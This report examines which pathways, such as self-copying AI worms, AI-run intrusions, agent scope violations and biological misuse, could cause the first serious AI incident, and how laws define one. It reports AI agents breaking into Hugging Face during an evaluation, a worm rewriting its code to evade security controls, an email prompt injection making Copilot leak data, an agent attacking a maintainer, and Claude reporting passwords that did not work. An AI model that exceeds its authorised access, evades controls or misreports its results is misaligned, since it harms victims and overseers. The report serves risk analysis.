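# Which threat pathways are most likely to produce the first serious AI safety incident

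## What counts as a serious AI safety incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Most are small, and people have long disagreed about what the first serious one will be. Some expect malicious software or AI-run hacking, neither of which requires general intelligence. Others expect a capable general-purpose system to act against its instructions. Part of the disagreement is about the technology, but much of it is about what counts as "serious". A single death is enough under European law, while California's main threshold is more than fifty people dead or badly injured. Some people put little weight on either number because they fear a system that its makers cannot stop, even if it has not hurt anyone yet.

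### Terms and pathways

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A spam filter doesn't qualify because it does only one. Lawmakers often use "foundation model" for roughly the same idea. SB 53, California's 2025 statute on the most advanced AI, defines a foundation model by its broad training data, generality of output, and adaptability to a wide range of distinct tasks. This wording comes from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in a public archive of AI laws.

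An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take a series of actions "by autonomously interacting with the world" (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). A chatbot's bad answer causes harm only if somebody acts on it, whereas an agent with a password can do the damage directly. Agents also make the damage harder to trace. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that an agent's incident unfolds over many reasoning steps, tool calls and reads from memory, so an investigator cannot explain it from one input and one output.

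Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The two can overlap. Ezell and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent in which security testers put malicious instructions into an email, and the agent disclosed the user's private data without the user's knowledge. If criminals had done the same, the attack would have been misuse by the criminals and also a failure of control for the user.

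A pathway is a chain of steps from an AI capability to harm. Five are the main candidates for the first serious incident:

- An AI worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine and uses an AI model to adapt to each one.
- In an intrusion run by people, human attackers choose the target and hand some or most of the hacking to AI.
- An agent outside its task acts on systems or data that nobody authorised it to touch, which is a scope violation.
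- A mistaken decision is a wrong output in a setting such as a hospital or a vehicle, where a person or a machine acts on it and someone gets hurt.
- In biological misuse, someone makes or releases a pathogen or toxin with a model's help.

### Harm done

The obvious test of seriousness is the damage. The most general definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, for which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, wrote up the results of a long series of expert meetings. An event is an AI incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four harms:

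- injury or harm to the health of people;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

This definition is broad. Psychological harm falls under health, and a company's lost money or reputation falls under property. A developer can cause an incident by training a model on copyrighted text, before anyone uses the model. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms is an AI hazard. Perset and Aranda count near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, as hazards.

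In the same scheme, an AI incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. The most severe category is the AI disaster, which disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

The European Union's AI Act has almost the same list. Article 3(49), which *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes in full, omits "communities" and also omits "serious" from the clause on rights, so any infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights appears to qualify. By contrast, the infrastructure clause requires disruption that is both serious and irreversible. On a plain reading, a day-long national blackout would not meet that clause, though it could well count as serious harm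 to property. Article 73 uses this definition in its reporting duty, which covers only "high-risk" systems, meaning those used in ways the Act identifies as dangerous to health, safety or rights. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55, as the European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidance.

California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological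 or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

New York's legislators copied the figures of 50 people and one billion dollars, along with the three kinds of conduct, into the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The figure of 100 people, which still appears in commentary, comes from an earlier version that Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* summarised. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

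The Californian definition's conditions on conduct matter as much as its numbers, because an analyst who adopted them would rule out several of the five pathways before looking at any evidence. If a gang used a frontier model to shut down a hospital network, supervised it throughout, and sixty patients died, the attack would seem to fall outside the cyberattack clause, which requires the absence of meaningful human oversight. A diagnostic model that misreads scans and kills sixty people also seems to fall outside the definition, because it has not evaded anyone's control or done anything resembling murder. An AI worm that runs on a small, freely available model seems to be excluded too, however much it destroys, because that model is not a frontier model. Biological misuse fits the definition best, though the statute excludes harm from information that the public could already get, in much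 the same form, from a source other than a foundation model.

The harm thresholds can still be used without the conditions. Whatever the pathway, an incident can be called "serious at the European level" if it kills at least one person or seriously harms health, property or the environment, and "serious at the Californian level" if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses.

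At the European level, the first serious incident has probably happened already. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) test reporting rules on ten cases, one of which is psychological harm to chatbot users, with reported hospitalisations and deaths. Causation is hard to establish, they argue, because nobody can say whether any single user would have been harmed without the AI. Citing OpenAI's figures, they report that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They call this a "standing condition". Because it has no starting date, it fits poorly with a question about which event comes first. That is a reason to treat it separately from the five pathways, even if its total harm turns out to be larger than theirs.

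Anyone who defines a serious incident by deaths alone also has to decide whether to count deaths in war. Another of the ten cases is the Israeli military's reported use of AI systems to identify targets. Gomez and colleagues' procedure excludes this case at an early step, regardless of the death toll, because the procedure follows the exemptions for military use in existing regulation.

### Danger before harm

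These definitions mostly require that somebody was hurt, so they can exclude some of the most dangerous events, which hurt nobody at the time.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Yet anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, possibly for years. (Gomez and colleagues quote a slightly broader wording that includes property damage, but it comes from the statute's chapter on whistleblowers.) The list also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The only item without a harm requirement covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must demonstrate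 materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside any evaluation designed to provoke it.

Gomez and colleagues explain the problem with waiting for confirmed harm. The developer may see its model help someone towards a weapon, but cannot see what that person does next. The people who eventually see the harm cannot see the conversation. The developer therefore cannot know whether the legal threshold has been crossed, and it has little incentive to report anyway. They argue for acting before harm is confirmed when the window for intervention is narrow, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks already work like this: one case of smallpox triggers a duty to notify, even if no one has died.

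New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the 72 hours can start once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This speeds up reporting without changing what counts as an incident. Both states also require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. These summaries give officials some information before a disaster, but quarterly reporting is a poor way to get timely warning.

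There is still a decent argument for waiting until harm occurs. Outsiders can check whether someone died, but whether an event "could have been terrible" is a judgement, and a regulator who collected every such judgement would have too many to handle. Gomez and colleagues try to solve this with a short list of triggers: assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of weights, and loss of developer control. They add a separate check for near misses. In their trial, this check caught a case with low realised harm but severe potential harm, which a harm threshold would have missed. The case was an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Researchers got into it in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens.

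In the same trial, the procedure discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. Early triggers still depend on attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an event and what part AI played in it. The trial is also weak evidence for any particular list of triggers, because it covered only ten cases and was run by the people who designed the procedure. The gap in the statutes is clear from their wording and does not depend on the trial.

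### Control lost

A different test is whether people could still direct, constrain or stop the system, regardless of the damage. Damage is set aside because, in an early case, it depends heavily on what the system happened to have access to. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that made unintended changes to a user's machine and left it unusable. The loss was one computer, but the same agent behaving the same way on a hospital's servers would have done much more harm.

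The test is too broad. An agent that edits the wrong file has committed a scope violation, but few people would call that a serious safety incident if the agent stops when its user closes the laptop. Loss of control comes in degrees. A worse case on Gomez and colleagues' list involved a coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, and nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. The worst case would be a system that keeps going while the people responsible for it try to shut it down. SB 53 does not define "loss of control," so it is unclear where on this scale the term begins to apply. The statute also requires harm to follow, but a single bodily injury is enough.

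### Public response

In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defined a "warning shot" as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. By "substantial" he meant that more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive change their minds. A very persuasive book could meet this definition, so it makes sense to keep the term for events that an AI system caused.

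Requiring a serious incident to convince half of those who doubt that AI could threaten human survival sets an extremely high bar. COVID-19 killed millions of people and probably did not convince half of the equivalent doubters about pandemics. A looser definition, which requires only that many doubters change their minds, is easier to meet but harder to measure. Both definitions depend on how people react to the incident, so a near miss that injures nobody could qualify, while a billion-dollar cyberattack might not if everyone blames the hackers.

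Kokotajlo thought warning shots were unlikely. His example of one was an AI about as capable as a very smart politician that escapes and tries to take over the world, but only manages to take over North Korea. He saw only a narrow range of ability between systems too weak to scare anyone and systems too strong to fail, and he expected a system in that range to wait for a better chance. The argument holds up reasonably well if a warning shot has to involve seizing a country. It looks much weaker if killing or badly frightening a lot of people is enough, because plenty of humans can do that with no prospect of taking over anything.

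The three tests can disagree about a single event. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Pustozerova and colleagues cite OpenAI's account as an example of agents exceeding their intended boundaries and gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. The harm done makes the breach an AI incident in the OECD's broad sense, which counts a company's losses as harm to property, but no known death or loss brings it anywhere near the Californian level. The breach clearly qualifies under the test of lost control. It is unclear whether it meets Kokotajlo's standard, because nobody seems to have counted how many sceptics changed their minds.

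## AI worms that copy themselves between machines

The oldest worry about AI malware is a virus that can read code, which would not require general intelligence. A short post on the forum LessWrong, *Nonsuperintelligent AI threat*, describes a virus that studies how the programs on a machine process input from the internet and works out how to make them run whatever the attacker likes. Its author wrote that viruses had historically been annoyances, and asked how much smarter one would have to be to do as much damage as an electromagnetic pulse that hit the whole planet.

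In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger developed the idea further, expecting future viruses to adapt to several kinds of hardware and to trick people through chat. The "narrow" AI they describe lacks general human intelligence but can be superhuman in one field, such as finding software flaws or writing phishing emails. The danger depends on how many machines such a virus can reach and how powerful each one is. A virus in the control systems of nuclear weapons would need to reach only a few. They also thought the threat grows if superintelligent AI arrives late, provided dangerous hardware is widespread by then.

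The argument's first claim, that skill at breaking into computers is enough for malware to spread widely, is clearly right, since worms with no intelligence have done it. Its second claim, that wide spread would lead to catastrophe, is less certain because it depends on what the infected machines control. Turchin and Denkenberger's extinction scenario requires billions of sophisticated, largely autonomous robots, which nobody has built. But freezing a billion dollars' worth of office computers would be enough for a first serious incident.

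The prediction was also wrong about the type of model. The AI worms that researchers have built so far run on general-purpose language models, mostly small ones by current standards, rather than on models specialized for computer security.

### How a worm spreads

The simplest model of an epidemic describes the spread of a worm reasonably well. Let I be the number of infected machines and N the number that the worm is able to infect. Let b be the number of new infections that each infected machine causes per day while almost every other machine is still clean. Then

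dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

The left side is the number of new infections per day. The term in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines that are still clean. It starts close to 1, so infections grow exponentially at first and double every 0.69/b days (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Later, more attempts land on machines that already carry the worm, so growth slows and I levels off at N.

People also clean up their machines. If they clean a fraction g of the infected ones each day, the equation becomes

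dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − gI

Suppose each infected machine infects b others per day while most vulnerable machines are still uninfected, and is cleaned at a rate of g per day, after which it can be infected again. It then stays infected for 1/g days on average and infects about b/g others in that time. If b is below g, each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the worm dies out, however many vulnerable machines there are. If b is above g, the number of infected machines settles at N(1 − g/b), where N is the number of vulnerable machines. With b at 0.5 and g at 0.1, for example, it settles at four fifths of the vulnerable machines.

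The model is crude because it assumes that every machine can reach every other equally easily and that a cleaned machine can be reinfected. The second assumption is usually wrong for an ordinary worm, which carries a fixed set of attacks, so installing the right patches permanently removes a machine from N.

An AI model changes this by letting a worm work out a separate attack for each machine it meets, as Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, who led the work, explained in an AFP interview published by The Standard that some of the weaknesses are reused passwords and badly configured databases rather than software bugs, so no single patch fixes them. N therefore includes every machine with any weakness that the AI model can find and use, and a machine with one hole patched may stay in N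 because it has another. Guan and colleagues add that surviving copies can reinfect machines that defenders have cleaned, as the simple model assumes.

But AI also changes b, and mostly lowers it. An ordinary worm launches a prepared attack in seconds, while a language model has to examine each target and try different approaches. If b is below g, a larger N doesn't help the worm spread.

As an illustration, if a slow worm doubled its infections every three days and nobody cleaned any machines, it would grow from one machine to 2,097,152 in 21 doublings, or about 63 days. That is a realistic size for a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one group's control). The Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). The 63-day estimate assumes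 that the worm can infect far more than two million machines. If it can infect exactly two million, it would have only half of them by day 63 and would reach nine tenths around day 72.

If the number of infected machines doubles every three days, the infection rate b is 0.23 per day, so each infected machine infects another about every 4.3 days. If owners clean their machines after a month on average, the same growth takes about 74 days. If they clean them within four days, the worm dies out.

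Four days gives a company with a security team plenty of time to respond, but there is little hope that anyone will fix a TV box in a living room that quickly. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News, in *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, that many such devices cannot be fixed once someone finds a flaw. He said that people patch a home router by throwing it away and buying a new one. Slowness is therefore a serious handicap for a worm on a monitored network, but much less of one among cheap devices that nobody checks.

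### The damage record

Robert Tappan Morris released his worm in 1988. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* counts it among the internet-wide disasters that made the need for security rules and laws obvious. People usually say it infected about 6,000 machines in roughly a day, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time, but that figure began as a guess, and estimates of the cost vary widely.

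The two worms of 2017 did far more harm. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya followed about six weeks later and spread from Ukraine into multinational companies within hours. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. An accidental kill switch halted WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions of these worms could have cost something like $100 billion.

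By these rough figures, WannaCry was at about California's threshold for a serious incident, and NotPetya was well above it. An AI worm would count as serious if it caused about as much harm as either of these worms, which did not use AI and struck within two months of each other.

Worms like WannaCry and NotPetya don't appear every year, apparently because the exploits (ready-made methods of breaking in) they rely on are so hard to build. Both worms used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploits" for exploits like these, which need no action by the user, give the attacker high privileges remotely, and work on very widely used software. In their view, building one is much harder than the rest of the work of making a destructive worm. Willingness seems to be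 less of a constraint, since individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005 that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Security then improved, and states carried out the recent major attacks.

If AI made elite exploits easy to develop, the hobbyists could come back. Halstead and Righetti asked a small group of security experts and forecasters (17 to 21 people per round) to suppose that anyone could download an AI model that enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to build an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. On that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion worm attack in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold. Using their own model, Halstead and Righetti estimate an extra $1–10 billion a year in damage from the first major attack alone.

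I would treat these estimates as accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because the group was tiny and its members disagreed a lot about who would be willing and able to attack. The timing forecasts are also out of date. The median expert expected AI to provide this much help by 2031 and the median forecaster by 2029, but both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which is far better at building exploits than its predecessors. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative. They do not think the threshold has been crossed, because at the time of writing no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public.

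Their scenario does not need an AI worm in the strict sense. A hacker could use AI to write the exploit and then release an ordinary worm with no model inside. It would spread as fast as WannaCry, and a single patch would eventually stop it. This ordinary worm is a strong candidate for the first serious incident because it keeps the speed that made WannaCry damaging in 2017 and uses AI only to write the exploit, the step that has been holding attackers back.

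### A worm that adapts to each machine

The Toronto prototype, by contrast, does not use elite exploits. Guan and colleagues used an open-weight language model from 2025 (one whose weights anyone can download), which they do not name and did not retrain. The model runs on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory, the kind found in data centres and research clusters.

In earlier evaluations, models of this size had seemed too weak for such attacks because they lose track of what they have tried and write code with syntax errors. Guan and colleagues suspected that the models lacked knowledge rather than reasoning ability, so they built software around the model to compensate. The software splits an attack into finding a machine, getting in, gaining administrator rights and installing a copy. At each stage it gives the model only the relevant information, keeps notes, and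 makes the model drop an approach that keeps failing. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs the language model there, and copies on weaker machines send their queries to it. Because the model runs on hijacked machines, the attacker pays nothing for computing and no AI company can cut the worm off.

The researchers released it into a sealed network of 33 virtual machines, which included servers, workstations and small connected devices, and left it alone for seven days. They did this 15 times. On average the worm:

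- correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities;
- gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines;
- installed working copies of itself on 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network.

The chains of copies were about five generations long on average and seven at most. (The paper gives the second result as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches 23.1 out of the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified.)

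Single attempts were much less reliable. The worm identified the weakness in 82% of attempts but exploited it in only 44%. When exploitation failed, the model had usually chosen a sensible attack but written faulty code for it. After gaining access, the worm copied itself successfully 88% of the time, using tools that the researchers had written. It did well overall because it made repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, three tries at 44% would succeed 82% of the time, but in practice many of the failures were concentrated on the difficult machines.

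A worm can retry freely only when nobody notices its failed attempts. The test network had no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection system, and the researchers had planted at least one exploitable weakness on every machine. In the epidemic model, they measured b with g set to zero and every machine counted in N. That was a reasonable way to test whether a small model can do the reasoning, which was their aim. But as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, the test provides very little evidence of how the worm would do in a company where most machines are secure and each failed attempt might set off an alarm. They also left out anything that would help the worm hide, so a criminal's version could be stealthier than theirs.

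Gizmodo reported that the worm took about five days to infect half the network, and Guan and colleagues describe the early growth as linear. An epidemic should grow exponentially at the start. Thirty-three machines may be too few to show this, but either way the experiment gives no doubling time that could be applied to the internet. The timings may also overstate how fast the worm would spread, because in the main runs its language model ran on a shared pool of GPUs outside the test network. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured GPU in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

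The worm was also tested on three extra machines with vulnerabilities that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given public information about the flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This result is more worrying than the headline figures because many organisations take months to install patches. WannaCry and NotPetya both exploited a flaw for which a patch had existed for months, so a worm that can use a new flaw within days of its publication would find plenty of targets.

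The worm in Guan and colleagues' paper sometimes rewrote its own code to get around local security controls, without being told to. The researchers give this as a reason for putting the containment outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach it. The paper was still under peer review when they released it.

### Worms on cheap devices

A worm that needs data-centre GPUs can run only where they are available. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic staff members Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a worm could carry its model with it and run it on household devices. They concluded from several separate experiments that small models cannot do this yet but may be only months away from it.

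Researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each and split a single model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across all of them. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. A token is a word or part of one, so this is very slow.

Malware that carries a model has to get the model running on whatever machine it reaches. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, managed to do this on eight of nine types of hardware, from hobbyist boards to Macs and servers. Scripps News reported that when each new copy of the AI inherited notes from earlier attempts, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

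In the last experiment, the researchers tested how an agent spreads by starting it on one of eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. With GLM-5.2, a very large open-weight model, the agent reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model tested completed the cycle by itself.

In the spreading test, GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server throughout because it has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, too much for the simulated devices. On each device it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model that had done none of the work. As Tom's Hardware points out, the study shows that a huge model on an outside server can direct the copying, and that small models can set themselves up on unfamiliar hardware. It does not show a small model spreading by itself. The researchers had also left the devices without password protection,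 so breaking in took the agent little effort.

Many real attacks would fail at the break-in stage. UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026) points out that a model still needs a way into the device, the right permissions and enough computing power, and that being AI does not get it into a properly secured system. But many owners have not secured their systems. Default passwords and years-old software are common on cheap devices, and Kimwolf's operators found two million devices without a worm that could reason.

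Speed is a bigger problem for the worm. From the measured rates, Anthropic estimates that setting up the model on a new device would take 28–51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71–150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B, if they ran on TV boxes like the ones in the test. If each set-up produces one more working copy, the number of copies doubles in that time. Starting from one copy, the 21 doublings needed to reach about two million would take 25–45 days with the smaller model and 62–131 days with the larger one. This calculation from Anthropic's figures leaves out the time needed to find and enter each device, and it is generous to the larger model, which needed 15 boxes to run one copy. Tom's Hardware is reassured by its own calculation that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 "agent-years", but that figure is at most slightly reassuring because it is the total work, and the number of agents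 sharing it grows with every infection.

Spreading faster also makes a worm easier to detect. Each new host may have to receive a file of several gigabytes, and a model split across many machines generates constant traffic between them. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's view that this trade-off between stealth and speed favours defenders. In the epidemic model, a worm that raises b also tends to raise g, because people notice it. An attacker can avoid some of the traffic by putting the model on only a few of the infected machines, or by using ordinary code for routine work and AI only when something unexpected happens. The second option looks like the most practical design, but neither study tested it on a real network.

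It is also unclear what the attacker would gain. Anthropic estimates that a fleet the size of Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of the larger model, but so slowly that their combined output would match that of about 40 Nvidia H100 chips, which fit in a handful of servers. An attacker who wants computing power would do better to rent it with a stolen credit card. The fleet would be more useful to someone who wants to cause damage, since two million hijacked devices can flood a target with traffic whether or not any of them can run a language model.

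### Outside the laboratory

Anthropic forecasts that models of up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, and that small self-spreading models may be possible soon after. That deadline has not yet passed. The forecast extends the past trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score of general ability. Extending that trend is a rather indirect way to predict whether a small model can finish a long, fiddly job without a fatal mistake.

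There is some evidence that small models were already close. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Palisade Research had agents break into a machine through a flaw in a web application and set up a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, which is under Anthropic's 30-billion-parameter threshold, succeeded in 33% of attempts. The test was harder than Anthropic's in that the agent had to find and exploit a real kind of flaw, but easier in that the model ran on a data-centre GPU. A small model could well pass a test like Anthropic's by December and still be useless on a TV box, which is much slower and has much less memory.

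Nobody appears to have confirmed an AI worm outside a laboratory. Jaydeep Singh, who manages the security company Kaspersky's business in India, said in mid-October 2026 that "we have not yet seen a fully autonomous AI worm spreading across real networks", as Kumari reported in *TVs, appliances could become launchpads for AI-driven attacks*. Anthropic had not seen a full rogue replicator either. The lack of sightings is decent evidence that no large AI worm existed at that point, because the designs tested so far are easy to detect. It is weaker evidence against a small outbreak, or against a mostly conventional worm that occasionally consulted a model.

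Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that Anthropic's study had not been independently verified, though he found it unsurprising and in line with similar work. Critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to protect its market position, so a replication would be useful. The company itself called its estimate of speed and reach rough, because it rests on one type of device and one past botnet. Chandrasekaran thought the bigger threat at present was people using AI to improve their own attacks.

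Papernot stressed that a human launched his team's worm, even though it needed no help afterwards. The first AI worm to cause serious harm will therefore probably begin as misuse, and its timing will depend on when someone with the skill to build one decides to release it. That person may then be unable to stop or contain it. Removing any single machine does not stop the Toronto worm from spreading, and NotPetya's makers could not keep even a much simpler worm inside Ukraine.

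## Human attackers using AI to run intrusions

Criminals and spies already use AI agents to break into real organisations. In November 2026, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, Italy and Switzerland warned about such attacks within two weeks of each other. Nobody has publicly tied a death or a billion-dollar loss to any of the attacks they described.

### The stages of an intrusion

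Most intrusions go through the same stages, whoever or whatever carries them out. Google's threat analysts use a list of five, which appears in Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. In plain terms, the attackers:

- look for targets and scan them for weaknesses;
- get in, for example with a stolen password or through a software flaw;
- make sure they can come back, and obtain an administrator's rights;
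- explore the internal network and move to other machines on it;
- do what they came for, such as stealing data or locking files for a ransom.

Attackers now use AI to some extent in all of these, and in the preparation beforehand. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who asked models to map the finance and security departments of large companies to help them write more convincing phishing emails. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends a description of the phone's screen to one of Google's Gemini models and uses the model's answer to decide where to tap or swipe.

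Attacks vary a lot in how much the AI does by itself. In an assisted attack, a person does the hacking and asks a model for help with parts of it. In a partly autonomous attack, a person starts and steers an agent that carries out several connected steps. A fully autonomous attack would go from the first scan to the final theft or damage without anyone stepping in.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, investigated a good example of the middle category in the spring of 2026. A person broke into a company's cloud systems, decided what to steal, and used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords and access keys in under six hours. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the agents ran the scanning, fixed their own technical problems and stole thousands of credentials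 belonging to other organisations.

### Counting the attacks

The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) sorts reported attacks into much the same three categories. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks since January 2023. AI assisted a person in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25. The total covers more than intrusions, because many of the assisted cases are frauds that used faked voices or video, such as the deepfake video call that deceived the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong.

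The database also grades the evidence that attackers used AI at all:

- "Confirmed" (146 cases) means that the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says so, with evidence such as the provider's records or recovered prompts.
- "Strong" (110 cases) means that a credible security firm or agency infers it from traces, such as comments in the code that look like a model's.
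- "Suspected" (33 cases) means that AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim.

The annual totals rose from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. These totals don't measure the growth rate of attacks because, as the database's compilers warn, they include only what somebody noticed and wrote up. Some of the rise may come from investigators looking for AI much harder than they did in 2024, and from security companies having a commercial reason to publish what they find. The totals can also undercount attacks, since an attacker who runs a model on his own hardware leaves no records with a provider, and one entry can cover a campaign with a hundred victims. Of the 289 cases, 201 rest on a single independent publisher, so one company's bad judgement could distort the record.

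AI did at least part of the attack work, rather than helping a person do it, in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. Some of this increase may reflect publishers' preference for dramatic stories, but a rise from zero to 45% in two years is probably mostly real.

### From one campaign to many

The best-known early case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. *Agentic AI in Offensive Security* (Huang, 2025) calls it the first large-scale espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The security company Trend Micro also describes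 the human involvement as minimal. This is better evidence than most because Anthropic could see what its model did, but outsiders had little to check Anthropic's account against. Claude also made mistakes, and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

The company Gambit Security then reported that an attacker had used Claude to steal data from several Mexican government agencies around the turn of the year. Some of the agencies denied a breach, so this case is less certain.

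In its March 2026 annual report, Mandiant did not directly blame AI for the previous year's breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.

Two months later Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so there is no patch for it. The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid username and password skip the second step of a two-step login on a popular system administration tool. A group of criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. Google warned the tool's maker and may have stopped the criminals in time.

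The evidence that AI was involved comes from the exploit's code, which contained an invented severity score and tutorial-style explanations that a working criminal would have little reason to write. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked for the code. Google has high confidence that AI helped both find the flaw and write the exploit. It notes that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, a kind of error that language models are better at spotting than conventional scanning tools.

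In early September Google said it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous pipeline on real targets. The number of reported cases then rose sharply, apparently because good tools had become free. The most notorious of these tools is ARTEX, which an anonymous developer published in July 2026 for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points. ARTEX coordinates several agents and connects to an outside AI model of the user's choice. The developer took it down in October because people were abusing it, but others had already copied it.

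On 25 September a hacker launched AI agents against more than 1,200 websites. Over the next few weeks the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that the hacker had nothing more to do after launching them, and that the AI cost about $5,000. That is about $50 per company breached, so the low success rate of around 8% hardly matters.

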